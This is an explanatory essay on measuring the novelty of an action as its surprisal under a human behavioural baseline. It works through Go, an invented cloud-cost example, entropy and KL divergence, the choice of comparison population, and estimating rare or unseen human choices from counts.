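# Scoring the novelty of an action by its improbability under human behaviour

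## What the score measures

One way to score the novelty of an action is by how unlikely other people would be to take it in the same situation. The best-known example comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a winner of 18 world titles, and won four. Google wrote afterwards that the program's 37th move in the second game had "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human". Lee won the fourth game with the help of an unusual 78th move, to which Google gave the same odds.

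The program's move and Lee's move each had a probability of 1 in 10,000 under human play, so each scores 13.3, the base-2 logarithm of 10,000. The score depends only on this probability, so it measures how far a move is from usual human play, regardless of who made it or whether it was good. A blunder that strong players commit once in 10,000 such positions would also score 13.3. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, the laboratory's page on the project, describes Lee's move as "just as unlikely and inventive" as the program's, but the score measures only how unlikely the moves were.

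The odds are an estimate. In an exhibition text from the Barbican Centre, Fan Hui, a professional player who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo in October 2015, attributes the figure for move 37 to AlphaGo's own calculations. AlphaGo contained a network that had learned to predict human moves. Fan also claims in the text that no experienced player would ever have made the move. Strictly, the two statements disagree, since "never" means a probability of zero, which gives an infinite score. Rounding in the figure has a limited effect on the score. True odds of 1 in 5,000 would give 12.3, and 1 in 20,000 would give 14.3.

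The score depends on whose behaviour is used to calculate the probability. Google DeepMind gives move 37 a 1 in 10,000 chance "of being used", with no mention of people. But AlphaGo chose the move, and a program's first choice can be rare among people. The score also depends on when the people were playing. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells insiders' accounts of the project, includes the remark that people "had not anticipated" move 37. It also describes how top players now study the corner patterns of AlphaGo Zero, a later version, and treat them as the new norm. Such a pattern would score high against the players of 2016 and much lower against those who have since learned it.

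### From a probability to a score

A policy is a rule that gives each available action a probability in each situation. In Go it gives every legal move a probability for every position on the board. The human baseline is also a policy, one meant to match how a stated group of people would act in the same situation. Write q(a) for the probability that the human baseline gives to action a in the situation at hand. The surprisal of a is then

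surprisal(a) = −log₂ q(a)

The minus sign is there because the logarithm of a number below 1 is negative. An action that everyone takes has a probability of 1 and a surprisal of 0. In base 2, the unit is the bit, and each halving of the probability adds 1 bit. Moves 37 and 78, at 13.3 bits, are slightly less likely than 13 heads in a row from a fair coin. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat, which equals 1.44 bits, so the same two moves come to 9.2 nats. Machine learning papers often use nats, so it is easy to misread a comparison between two papers that use different units.

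The score uses a logarithm so that the surprisals of unrelated choices add, although the plain probability would put the actions in the same order. Suppose an agent makes two unrelated choices, one that a quarter of people would make and one that an eighth of people would make. The chance that a person would make both is 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/32. The surprisals of the two choices are 2 bits and 3 bits, and the surprisal of the pair is 5 bits. Apart from the choice of unit, no other continuous function of the probability has this property. Surprisals also add for choices that depend on each other, provided that the second is calculated from the probability of the second choice given the first.

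*Satisficing Mentalizing* (2019), a paper on models that infer an agent's beliefs and goals from its actions, points out that a running total of surprisal can never go down, because no action has a negative surprisal. A long plan made of ordinary steps can therefore outscore a single extraordinary step. For example, twenty steps in a row, each the choice of 60% of people, add up to 14.7 bits, which is more than the score for move 37.

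### Six ways to cut a computing bill

In this invented example, an agent must cut a company's computing bill, and 10,000 engineers have faced the same task. Each engineer picked one of six options: 6,000 switched off idle servers, 3,000 negotiated a discount with the supplier, 979 moved the work to a region where computing costs less, 10 redesigned a nightly job so that the company no longer needed it, 10 deleted the backups, and 1 renamed every server. The table also lists each option's value, which is how good the action is by a standard separate from its probability, on a scale where switching off idle servers counts as 1.

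| Action | Human probability | Surprisal (bits) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off idle servers | 0.60 | 0.74 | 1.0 |
| Negotiate a discount | 0.30 | 1.74 | 0.9 |
| Move to a cheaper region | 0.0979 | 3.35 | 0.8 |
| Redesign the nightly job | 0.001 | 9.97 | 1.5 |
| Delete the backups | 0.001 | 9.97 | −5 |
| Rename every server | 0.0001 | 13.29 | 0 |

Among the three common options, value falls slightly as surprisal rises, as one would expect if engineers mostly know what works. This pattern does not hold in the tail, the actions to which the human baseline gives very low probability. The best action on the list, redesigning the job, and by far the worst, deleting the backups, both score 9.97 bits. Rescaling cannot separate them, because any formula whose only input is the probability must give both the same number. Renaming the servers has the highest score, although it saves nothing.

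People may rarely take an action because it doesn't occur to them, or because they see at once that it is pointless or dangerous. The count is equally low in both cases, so anyone who reads 9.97 bits as "inventive" is adding information about the action that was not in the calculation.

### Averages, entropy and KL divergence

So far, each score applies to one action. If an agent faces the same situation many times, we can also average its scores, but this measure misleads most easily when averaged.

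Start with the engineers themselves. The average surprisal of a policy's own choices is its entropy, usually written H:

H(q) = −Σ q(a) log₂ q(a)

The sum runs over all available actions. In the example it is 0.60 × 0.74 + 0.30 × 1.74 + 0.0979 × 3.35, plus about 0.02 from the three rare options, which comes to 1.31 bits. Entropy measures how varied the choices are. It would be 0 if every engineer did the same thing and 2.58 bits if they split evenly over the six options.

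Entropy also shows how much surprisal is normal in a given situation. *DeepCreativity* (2022), a proposal for measuring creativity with neural networks, gives the example of ten equally likely events. Each has a surprisal of 3.32 bits, yet nobody is surprised when one of them happens. The entropy is also 3.32 bits, so a surprisal of that size is normal in this situation.

Now let an agent act by its own policy, and write p(a) for the probability that it takes action a. The agent's choices follow p, while the scores still come from q, so its average surprisal under the human baseline is −Σ p(a) log₂ q(a). For any action that the agent might take,

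−log₂ q(a) = −log₂ p(a) + log₂ [p(a) / q(a)]

because the two p(a) terms cancel. Multiplying both sides by p(a) and summing over the actions gives

−Σ p(a) log₂ q(a) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a) + Σ p(a) log₂ [p(a) / q(a)]

An agent's average surprisal under the human baseline equals its own entropy (the first sum on the right) plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of its policy from that baseline (the last sum). The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies assign the same probability to every action.

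The divergence depends on the direction in which it is measured. An agent that always switches off idle servers has a divergence of 0.74 bits from the engineers, but the engineers' divergence from that agent is infinite because they sometimes do things it never does.

Here are a few possible agents, with all figures in bits and rounded.

| Policy | Average surprisal | Own entropy | KL divergence from the human baseline |
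|---|---|---|---|
| Same probabilities as the engineers | 1.31 | 1.31 | 0 |
| Always switch off idle servers | 0.74 | 0 | 0.74 |
| Idle servers 42% of the time, discount 58% | 1.32 | 0.98 | 0.34 |
| Each of the six options equally often | 6.51 | 2.58 | 3.92 |
| Always redesign the nightly job | 9.97 | 0 | 9.97 |
| Always delete the backups | 9.97 | 0 | 9.97 |

The agent that always switches off idle servers averages 0.74 bits, well below the engineers' 1.31. Its choices therefore score as more typical of people than people's own choices, although no group of engineers always switches off idle servers. Matching the human average is also weak evidence that an agent behaves like people. The agent that divides its time between idle servers and discounts averages almost exactly 1.31 bits, although it never tries anything else.

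Cao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *mini-psych-agent*, gave language models 25 psychological tasks and scored their choices by the average log probability that a model of human behaviour assigned to them. This score is average surprisal with the sign reversed, and they took a high score as a sign of compatibility with human behaviour. One task was the N-back test, in which participants watch a sequence of items and report whether each one matches the item N places earlier. A policy of always answering "non-match" needs no memory and performs at chance. Its average surprisal was 0.249 nats, against 0.458 nats for real people, so it scored higher than they did.

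GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the models in the study, came close to that policy when it had no record of earlier trials. It answered "non-match" on 96.3% of trials, and its surprisal averaged 0.365 nats. With its full history, its accuracy, balanced over matches and non-matches, rose from 49.7% to 77.5%, but its surprisal also rose, to 0.472 nats. Treating low surprisal as human-likeness would therefore imply that the model became less human-like when it began to do the task properly.

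A policy that never varies has zero entropy, so by the identity its whole average score is KL divergence. For the "non-match" policy, that divergence from the human baseline is 0.249 nats. With memory, the two models whose action probabilities Cao and colleagues could estimate were closer to the baseline, at 0.042 to 0.197 nats. Over 20 tasks, in three of the four ways of supplying memory, a fall in entropy, meaning more predictable behaviour, accounted for 76 to 95% of the apparent gain in human-likeness. The action probabilities had to be approximated from the models' outputs, so the exact shares should be treated with some caution, but the direction is what one would expect from the algebra.

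A novelty score has the same problem in reverse, because an agent can raise its average by choosing at random. The agent that picks each option equally often gets 2.58 of its 6.51 bits from its own randomness. Reporting the KL divergence next to the average shows how much of the score comes from this randomness. But it doesn't distinguish the inventive action from the harmful one, so an agent that always redesigns the job and an agent that always deletes the backups have identical rows in the table.

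### Where the parts come from

The formula comes from Claude Shannon, who in 1948 built a theory of communication on a logarithmic measure of information. Under this measure, an improbable message carries more information than a probable one, whatever the message means. The word "surprisal" came into use a few years later. Psychologists reached a similar idea through creativity tests that give more credit for answers few other people give.

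*A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (2022) separates measures of surprise that use the probability of what happened from measures that use the observer's beliefs directly. The score here uses only the probability. If a manager learned that an agent had deleted the backups, she might change her opinion of it a great deal, and in a different direction than if it had redesigned the nightly job, but both actions score 9.97 bits.

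The score treats an action's surprisal under a human baseline as its novelty. No paper seems to have proposed exactly this score under a settled name, but several differ from it in only one respect. *Satisficing Mentalizing* applies the surprisal formula to observed actions and calls it "arguably the simplest surprise measure", but takes the probabilities from a model of the actor's own reasoning. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) uses the term "action negative log-likelihood", but its reference policy is the language model before reinforcement learning. Cao and colleagues use a human baseline, but to look for resemblance rather than novelty.

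Other work uses surprisal to measure the novelty of text rather than actions. *What Makes an Ideal Quote?* (2026) defines the "surprisal-based novelty" of a quotation as the average surprisal of its pieces of text in context. *A Content-Based Novelty Measure for Scholarly Publications* (2024) adds up the surprisal of an article's words under a distribution of scholarly writing.

Some measures of novelty in board games do not use log-probability. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) scores a human game of Go by how early it departs from all recorded move sequences. This score tends to fall as records accumulate, because a new game has more old sequences to match. Yang and Tuzhilin (2026), in *Towards Defining, Measuring and Leveraging Creativity in AI Applications*, compare chess moves with earlier human games. They count a move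 as new if nobody has played it before, and measure surprise by how far it lies from the average of the moves that players had made in the same position. They then multiply newness, surprise and value, so a move with no value scores zero for creativity however strange it is, whereas surprisal alone can give a worthless move a high score.

In this form, the score combines Shannon's measure, a policy that stands for people, and the psychologists' habit of treating rarity as a sign of originality. "Surprisal under the human baseline" is a clumsy name, but the last four words are needed because *Delightful Policy Gradient* (Osband, 2026) already uses "action surprisal" for the surprisal of an action under the agent's own current policy, as part of a training method. An agent that has learned to redesign the nightly job every time scores 0 bits under its own policy and 9.97 bits under the engineers'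 baseline.

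## Choosing the action, the situation and the people to compare with

Before estimating the probability that people would take an action, an evaluator has to decide what counts as the same action, what situation the people were in, and which people to count. The computing-bill example specified all three, with six options, one task and 10,000 engineers. Real cases rarely do, and each decision can change the score by five or ten bits.

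### How much detail an action includes

Suppose that half of all people would apologise after a certain mistake, in 1,000 equally likely wordings. The act of apologising scores 1 bit, but each wording has a probability of 0.5/1,000 = 0.0005 and scores 10.97 bits. If we score an agent's exact words, its apology therefore counts as more novel than the engineer's deletion of the backups, which scored 9.97 bits, even though half of people would also apologise.

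The gap follows from the rule for adding surprisals:

surprisal(wording) = surprisal(act) + surprisal(wording, given the act)

Here the total is 10.97 bits, with 1 bit from the decision to apologise and 9.97 bits from picking one wording out of 1,000. Scoring exact wordings therefore gives higher novelty scores to acts that people can carry out in many ways.

The same effect appears when language models, which give a probability to every possible string of text, are used to answer multiple-choice questions. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a person who wants to submerge himself in water and can choose between a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. Only "whirlpool bath" makes sense, but a model also gives probability to "bathtub", which is not on the list, and this leaves less for the listed answer. In another example, OpenAI's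 GPT-3 correctly ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "Canada" higher when the correct option is written "U.S. of A." The idea is the same and only the phrase is rarer, so a novelty score based on the probability of the string would count an unusual phrase as an unusual answer.

Holtzman and colleagues corrected for this by dividing an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a short neutral prompt, such as "because". A rare phrase is improbable in both places, so its rarity largely cancels out. With the largest GPT-3 model, accuracy rose from 61.0% to 66.7% on the set of everyday questions that includes the bath example, but fell from 57.6% to 53.5% on another set. The ratio is useful for picking an answer, but it can exceed 1 and isn't the probability that someone would give that answer, so for a novelty score it is better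 to add up the probabilities of the answer's different wordings.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) calculates the probability lost to synonyms by subtracting the probability of the answer as written from the total probability of the answer and its synonyms. For one wording of the apology, this is 0.5 − 0.0005 = 0.4995. The paper also shows that competition between wordings cannot change a model's top choice as long as the probability on unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the two best options. But any probability lost to synonyms, however small, raises the surprisal score.

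Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, added up the probabilities of answers with the same meaning to find questions on which a language model makes up arbitrary answers. For each question, they drew ten answers from the model and used a second model to check whether two answers imply each other in the context of the question. For example, "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" imply each other if the question asks for the capital of France. They grouped answers that imply each other and summed their probabilities to get the group's probability. They then calculated the entropy over groups instead of strings.

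When they had no access to a model's probabilities, they used the share of sampled answers in each group. An evaluator can do the same with people by sorting their actions into groups and counting the actions in each.

Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, entropy over groups separated right answers from wrong ones with an average score of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over strings. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. This is decent evidence that grouping removes noise, at least for short factual answers.

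Deciding which answers count as the same also requires judgement. In one example, a model was asked when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some of the sampled answers gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998. The procedure grouped answers only if each implied the other. Since the year doesn't imply the full date, it put these answers in separate groups and wrongly marked the model as unsure. For claims taken from longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule, under which one answer must imply the other and neither may contradict the other. Both rules are reasonable, but the looser one would put the two BSkyB answers in one group instead of two.

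Most actions are not sentences, so nobody can test whether one implies another. An evaluator can instead treat two actions as the same if they have the same effects on the things the evaluator cares about. Evaluators can still group actions in many ways, and the grouping affects the scores. If the ten engineers who redesigned the nightly job each did it differently, and we count every redesign separately, each scores 13.29 bits instead of 9.97. An evaluator might also group deleting backups with removing idle servers as "remove unused resources". That group has a probability of 0.601, so deleting the backups, the most harmful action on the list, would score 0.73 bits and rank as the most ordinary.

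When regrouping changes a score, merging groups lowers it and splitting them raises it. Anyone who writes the grouping rule after seeing what the agent did can therefore shift the score a long way in either direction. Writing the rule beforehand, and having the actions sorted by people who don't know which ones came from the agent, guards against this.

The level of detail should depend on the purpose, since the exact words matter in a poem but hardly matter in an apology. If both the act and its phrasing are of interest, an evaluator can use the addition rule to report them separately. For example, if half of people would apologise and only one apology in a million uses the same words, the act contributes 1 bit and the phrasing contributes 19.9 bits.

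In Go, the rules mostly determine what counts as one action, since a normal move places one stone on one point. But an empty board looks the same after a quarter turn, so opening moves at the matching points in the four corners could be counted as one action or as four. If players chose the four points equally often, counting them as four would add 2 bits to the novelty score of each move.

### What the people knew and could do

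The comparison also depends on the people's situation: what they know, how much time they have, which tools they can use, what they gain or lose, and what they are allowed to do.

Permissions are the easiest to put into numbers. Suppose that only 200 of the 10,000 engineers had permission to change the nightly job. The ten who redesigned it must have been among them. The probability of the redesign is 10/10,000 (9.97 bits) among all engineers, but 10/200 (4.32 bits) among those with permission. More than half of the original score therefore came from most engineers lacking permission. If the agent had permission, it should be compared with the 200.

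The same reasoning applies to tools and knowledge. An agent that can search a year of server logs in a minute may discover that nobody reads the nightly job's output. An engineer without the search tool may never find out, so her leaving the job alone is not evidence of what she would have done with the tool. The agent can also have less information than the people it is compared with. In the memory task of Cao and colleagues, a model with no record of earlier trials was in a different situation from the participants, who could remember them.

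Incentives are harder to match. An engineer who deletes the backups may lose her job, but the agent faces no such penalty. The action is then rare among people partly because of the penalty. An evaluator can rarely remove this difference, but can at least report it.

It can also make sense to compare the agent with people working with their usual tools and limits. A company may want this comparison to learn how an agent would change its operations, and records of ordinary work are much cheaper than an experiment under matched conditions. But the score then combines the effect of better access with the effect of different choices, so I would treat it as a measure of how unusual the outcome is in that workplace, not of how unusual the agent's judgement is.

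Matching situations can also be too strict. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Minkyu Shin and three co-authors found that by move 21, 99% of professional Go games had a sequence of moves that no earlier game had. After that point, an evaluator who requires an identical sequence has almost nobody to compare with. The evaluator can instead treat similar positions as one situation or use a model to predict what people would do in a new one.

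### Which people to count

Suppose that 1% of people belong to a group that chooses a certain action half the time, and that nobody else ever chooses it. Over everyone, the probability is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, and the action scores 7.6 bits. Within the group it scores 1 bit. The general formula for a mixed population is

q(a) = Σ w(g) q(a | g)

where w(g) is the share of people in group g and q(a | g) is the probability of the action within that group. The 6.6 bits between the two scores are the surprisal of belonging to the group. An agent can therefore get a high score under the pooled baseline just by acting like an ordinary member of a small profession.

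Mixing also affects the scores of action sequences. Suppose that members of the group face the same choice twice and decide independently each time. Someone who takes the action once must belong to the group, so the probability of taking it again is one half, and the second action adds only 1 bit. The total for both actions is 8.6 bits. Adding two pooled scores would give 15.3 bits, because a baseline that does not account for the first choice counts the improbability of group membership twice.

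Novices are plentiful, and a novice baseline shows what would look strange to the general public, but it scores routine professional knowledge as novel. Experts are the better comparison for an agent that does expert work, but there are fewer of them, so the estimates for rare actions are based on only a handful of cases. An expert baseline also gives high scores to beginners' mistakes. A bad move that beginners play one time in ten and experts one time in 10,000 scores 3.3 bits against beginners and 13.3 bits against experts.

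The comparison can also be with one individual or with everyone on record. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguishes these two senses of "new" in *Creativity in a Nutshell*. An idea is psychologically creative if it is surprising, valuable and new to the person who has it, and historically creative if, as far as we know, nobody has had it before. Her example is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare had the idea first, but it is new to her, and Boden counts it as imaginative unless someone had suggested the parts of it to her.

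For an assistant that works for one person, that person's own habits may be the most useful baseline, if enough of her past decisions are recorded to learn them from. A claim of discovery has to be checked against the historical record. Both comparisons differ somewhat from surprisal under a population. An action that one engineer in 10,000 has taken scores 13.3 bits, even though it has been done before. An action with no precedent has a count of zero, but its probability may still be above zero.

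Boden also distinguishes three kinds of surprise, and surprisal measures only the kind that "goes against statistics", as when a 100-to-1 outsider wins the Derby. Taken literally, those odds give a surprisal of 6.7 bits. She finds it more interesting when an idea turns out to fit a familiar style of thinking in a way nobody had noticed, and more interesting still when someone has an idea that had seemed impossible.

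### Three comparisons on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that human users set up and steer, shows how much the choice of population matters in practice. For *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) collected 13.5 million posts and comments by 181,585 agents from late January to mid-June 2026. Their main analysis kept the 30,076 agents that had posted regularly and at least ten times.

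They used a model to turn each text into a vector, a list of 3,072 numbers, so that texts with similar content lie close together. Distance was 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. From this they calculated three measures for each agent and week:

- the average distance between the agent's own texts from that week
- the average distance from each text to the five nearest texts by other agents in the same week
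- the average distance from each text to the five nearest texts in a sample of human writing on Reddit, a discussion site, from the same month

The measure that compares an agent with itself uses texts from a single week, so it captures how varied the agent's texts are more than how far they depart from its past. Each week the researchers ranked the agents on every measure, then took each agent's median rank over the weeks.

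| Rankings compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Own texts and other agents | 0.70 |
| Own texts and human writing | 0.09 |
| Other agents and human writing | −0.01 |

Agents with varied output also tended to differ from other agents, although 37% of the top fifth for variety were outside the top fifth for distance from other agents. Neither ranking predicted distance from human writing well. One agent, which wrote about investment, ranked above 98.8% of agents for variety and 58.9% for distance from other agents, but only 17.6% for distance from human writing. It would have seemed highly novel if compared only with its own output.

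These correlations are based on distances between texts rather than probabilities, so they don't carry over directly to surprisal. Lai and colleagues also warn against treating Reddit as a general standard of human creativity, because distance from it also depends on topic, genre and length. A post about server maintenance may lie far from most of Reddit without being original. Even so, a correlation of −0.01 over 30,000 agents is a strong reason to name the comparison population whenever a score is called novel.

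### When the people acted

Over the weeks of the Moltbook study, the agents' writing drifted slightly further from human writing. The researchers drew a fresh Reddit sample every month, so the drift may reflect changes in the agents, the people, or both. Any comparison over time has this problem, and it is severe when people learn from the machines.

Go has the longest detailed record. Shin and colleagues analysed 5.86 million professional moves made between 1950 and 2021, taking the first 60 from each game. They compared the chance of winning after each move with the chance after the move that KataGo, a superhuman Go program, chose in the same position. A move that lowers the chance of winning by 2 percentage points compared with the program's choice gets a quality of 98.

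They scored a game's novelty as 60 minus the number of the first move that departed from every earlier game, so a game that first departed at move 10 scored 50. The score fell before 2016, as one would expect with a growing record of games. It rose sharply after superhuman programs arrived in 2016 and 2017, because professionals were leaving known sequences earlier.

The quality of human players' new moves in Go also changed after the programs arrived. Before then, the move that took a game off the record was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, these new moves were 1.11 points better than before and other moves were 0.60 points better, so the difference shrank to 0.09.

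Shin and colleagues found that memorising the programs' moves does not fully explain this pattern. When they left out the roughly 40% of professionals' moves that matched KataGo's choice, the remaining moves still improved, and the rise in novelty also held among new moves that differed from the program's. They then added 600,000 computer moves to the record, dated just before the programs arrived so that copied sequences would no longer count as new, and the trend hardly changed. An evaluator therefore cannot bring an old human baseline up to date by adding a program's games to it, because people also changed in ways that they did not copy directly.

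The study compares one profession before and after an event but has no similar group that the event didn't affect, so it cannot establish how much of the change the programs caused. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026), a review, reports that superhuman programs caused only a modest and short-lived disruption when viewed against four centuries of recorded games. The variety of openings had peaked in the early 1980s and was already declining. The two accounts are compatible if professionals first broke away from old openings and then settled on new ones. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) cites earlier research that found rapid change followed by stabilisation, along with convergence on fewer patterns.

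Something similar may be happening in chess. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) found that the variety of openings across an online platform decreased as players gained experience with a program that analyses their games. When people converge, surprisal falls for the popular choices and rises for the abandoned ones. If an opening falls from 20% of games to 2%, its score rises from 2.3 to 5.6 bits, so a program that has always played it is scored as more novel even though its play hasn't changed.

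Pooling many years of data hides such shifts, just as pooling different groups of people hides the differences between them. Suppose a tenth of the recorded games date from after a change, and 40% of those contain the same opening, which nobody played before the change. The opening scores 4.6 bits against all the recorded games but only 1.3 bits against current players.

The right cutoff date for the human baseline depends on the question. To judge whether an agent found something that people had not, the baseline should end before people could learn from the agent. For AlphaGo's move 37, that means using games from before March 2016, though the result also depends on whose games the model of human play learned from. To judge whether an action would surprise people now, the baseline should be as recent as possible. However, recent records of human behaviour may include choices that came from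 a language model, such as when an engineer asks one for advice.

### A specification to fill in

Standards for testing AI models already ask for some of these details. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers who use a human baseline to state the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they had. It also asks for any differences between the human and model versions of the test. Developers without a human baseline are asked to explain why a comparison would be inappropriate or infeasible.

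A novelty score needs the same information, plus the grouping rule, the permissions, the incentives and the dates. The table fills these in for the computing-bill example, with invented details where the example had none. An evaluator should complete every row except the last before looking at the agent's choice.

| Item | What to state | Computing-bill example |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Level of detail and grouping rule | Changes count as the same if they affect the same systems in the same way |
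| Sorting | Who applies the rule, and what they know | Two engineers who don't know which actions are the agent's |
| Knowledge and time | What people could find out, and how long they had | A year of bills and server logs; one week |
| Tools | Software and help available, including AI | Standard cloud software; no AI assistant |
| Permissions | Who could take which actions | 200 of the 10,000 could change the nightly job |
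| Incentives | What people stood to gain or lose | Engineers answer for lost data |
| People | Number, qualifications and recruitment | 10,000 working engineers, from company records |
| Dates | When the people made their choices | January to December 2024 |
| Differences | Where the agent's situation departs from theirs | The agent has every permission and searches logs faster |
| Score | Surprisal, with the population named | Redesigning the job: 9.97 bits among all engineers, 4.32 among the 200 with permission |

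## Estimating rare human choices from recorded decisions

Once an evaluator has specified the action, the situation and the people, the simplest estimate of the action's probability is the share of recorded decisions in which people took it. If n(a) of N people took action a, the estimate is n(a)/N and the score is log₂[N/n(a)]. When 10 of 10,000 engineers chose a redesign, the score was 9.97 bits.

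The computing-bill example treated such shares as exact, but real records are a sample, and even a large one may contain very few cases of a rare action. The table gives limits on the true score, in bits, for 10,000 independent decisions. Each limit holds with 95% confidence.

| People who took the action | Score from the count | True score is above | True score is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.64 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
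| 10 | 9.97 | 9.2 | 10.8 |
| 1 | 13.29 | 11.0 | 17.6 |
| 0 | infinite | 11.7 | no limit |

With a count of 100, the score is accurate to within about a quarter of a bit. With a count of 1, the true score could be anywhere from 11 to nearly 18 bits, so the 13.29 bits for renaming every server were mostly due to chance. A count of 0 gives no usable estimate.

### Repairing a zero count

Suppose an agent cuts the bill in a way that none of the 10,000 engineers tried. The method's estimated probability is zero, so its surprisal is infinite, even though the next engineer might well do the same. Zero counts are common wherever people have many options. *Besting Good–Turing* (Han, Niles-Weed and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two-word English phrases, which are so numerous that even a large collection of text lacks most of them.

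The usual repair is to add a constant c to every count. With m possible actions, the estimate becomes

q(a) = [n(a) + c] / (N + cm)

With 1,000 recorded decisions and 250 possible actions, adding 1 to every count gives an action that nobody took a probability of 1/1,250, or a score of 10.3 bits. Adding 1/2 gives 11.1 bits, and adding 0.01 gives 16.6 bits. The records are identical in all three cases, so the 6.3-bit difference between the first and last scores comes entirely from the constant. The score also rises, to 19.9 bits, if the evaluator adds 1 but divides the same behaviour into a million possible actions.

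In effect, c is the number of imaginary people who took each action before the records began. Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty is not surprise*, used a formula of this kind in an experiment where the added 1 had a real meaning. Twelve participants clicked their way through a network of 11 images to find a goal image. The novelty of an image depended on how often the participant had met it, and Gerstner, in the lecture *The role of exploration, novelty, and surprise in RL*, writes the formula out:

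novelty(s) = −log { [C(s) + 1] / (t + number of images) }

Here C(s) is the number of times the participant has seen image s, and t is the number of steps so far. Every image starts at log₂ 11 = 3.5 bits. Participants took 118 steps on average to find the goal for the first time, and an image they had not seen by then would score 7.0 bits.

The researchers showed each participant all 11 images before the experiment, so the 1 in the formula can stand for a real encounter with an image, and the 11 counts every image available. Someone who scores an agent against office records usually has neither a known earlier encounter with each option nor a complete list of options. The formula also measures novelty to one person rather than rarity among people.

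Statisticians have long argued about zero counts because they matter in medicine. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent, a substance that makes tissue visible in X-ray images. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction. With two outcomes, reaction or no reaction, adding 1 to each count gives a reaction a score of 7.4 bits, and adding 0.01 gives 14.0 bits. Analysts often choose such constants to keep their own opinions out of the result, but when the count is zero, the result depends largely on the constant they choose.

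Winkler and colleagues recommend using what is already known. The old contrast agent caused a serious reaction in 1.5 of every 1,000 patients. They gave this rate about as much weight as data from 28 patients and, after the 167 patients, estimated a probability of 0.022%, which is 12.2 bits.

An evaluator with good evidence about similar actions could do the same. For example, she might know how often engineers replace a supplier when a different bill gets too high. But records that contain no case of the action do little to correct a bad starting guess, so the guess belongs in the specification she fills in beforehand.

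### The rule of three

An evaluator can avoid picking a constant by reporting a limit. If people take an action with probability p, the chance that it is absent from N independent decisions is (1 − p)^N. The largest p that leaves at least a 5% chance of this solves

(1 − p)^N = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives N ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/N. Under this rule, called the rule of three, an action absent from N independent decisions has a probability below about 3/N with 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule for samples of more than 30, as a reminder to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death.

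An upper limit on the probability is a lower limit on the surprisal:

surprisal(a) ≥ log₂(N/3)

With 10,000 decisions, an action that nobody took scores at least 11.7 bits. An evaluator needs about 30,000 decisions in the same situation to support a score of 13.3 bits, which is the score of AlphaGo's move 37. Each further bit doubles the number of decisions needed, so 20 bits would take more than 3 million.

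The decisions also have to be independent. If the 10,000 decisions came from 100 engineers who each repeated one choice 100 times, they would count as 100 decisions and support a score of only 5.1 bits. Matching the people's situation more closely to the agent's also shrinks the sample. If only the 200 engineers with permission to change the nightly job are counted, an action that none of them took scores at least 6.1 bits instead of 11.7.

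Drug regulators already use limits in this way. When a side effect first appears after a drug has gone on sale, their guidance bases its frequency category on 3 divided by the number of patients in the earlier trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make a side effect look more frequent than it is. Overstating an action's frequency lowers its novelty score, so an action that nobody took can look less novel than one that somebody did. In the first table, renaming every server has a counted score of 13.29 bits, while an action with a count of 0 has a limit of 11.7 bits. The fair comparison is between their limits, which are 11.0 bits for renaming every server and 11.7 bits for the action with a count of 0.

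Whether a limit is cautious depends on how the evaluator uses it. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn who was the first to test positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three puts the false-positive rate at no more than 3/13,000. A higher false-positive rate makes a positive result less worrying, so using this upper limit gave the baby only a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, while their best estimate of the rate gave 5.3%.

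A low estimate of surprisal is conservative if the evaluator wants to claim that an action is novel, but risky if she wants to show that an agent behaves much as people do, because the true surprisal could be far higher.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several rule-of-three limits gives a more pessimistic result than the 5% level implies. Suppose an agent takes three actions in different situations, and each action is absent from a separate set of 10,000 decisions. Adding the limits gives a total score of at least 3 × 11.7 = 35.1 bits. But if all three probabilities were as high as 3/10,000, we would expect nine cases across the records, and finding none would be very unlikely. Applying the 5% level once to all 30,000 decisions limits the sum of the three probabilities to 3/10,000. Their product is largest when each is 1/10,000, so the total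 score is at least 39.9 bits.

### The total probability of everything unseen

The rule of three covers one action at a time. The Good–Turing estimate covers all the actions that are missing from the records together. I. J. Good published it in 1953, after working with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking at Bletchley Park. If n₁ is the number of actions that exactly one person took, then

total probability of all unseen actions ≈ n₁/N

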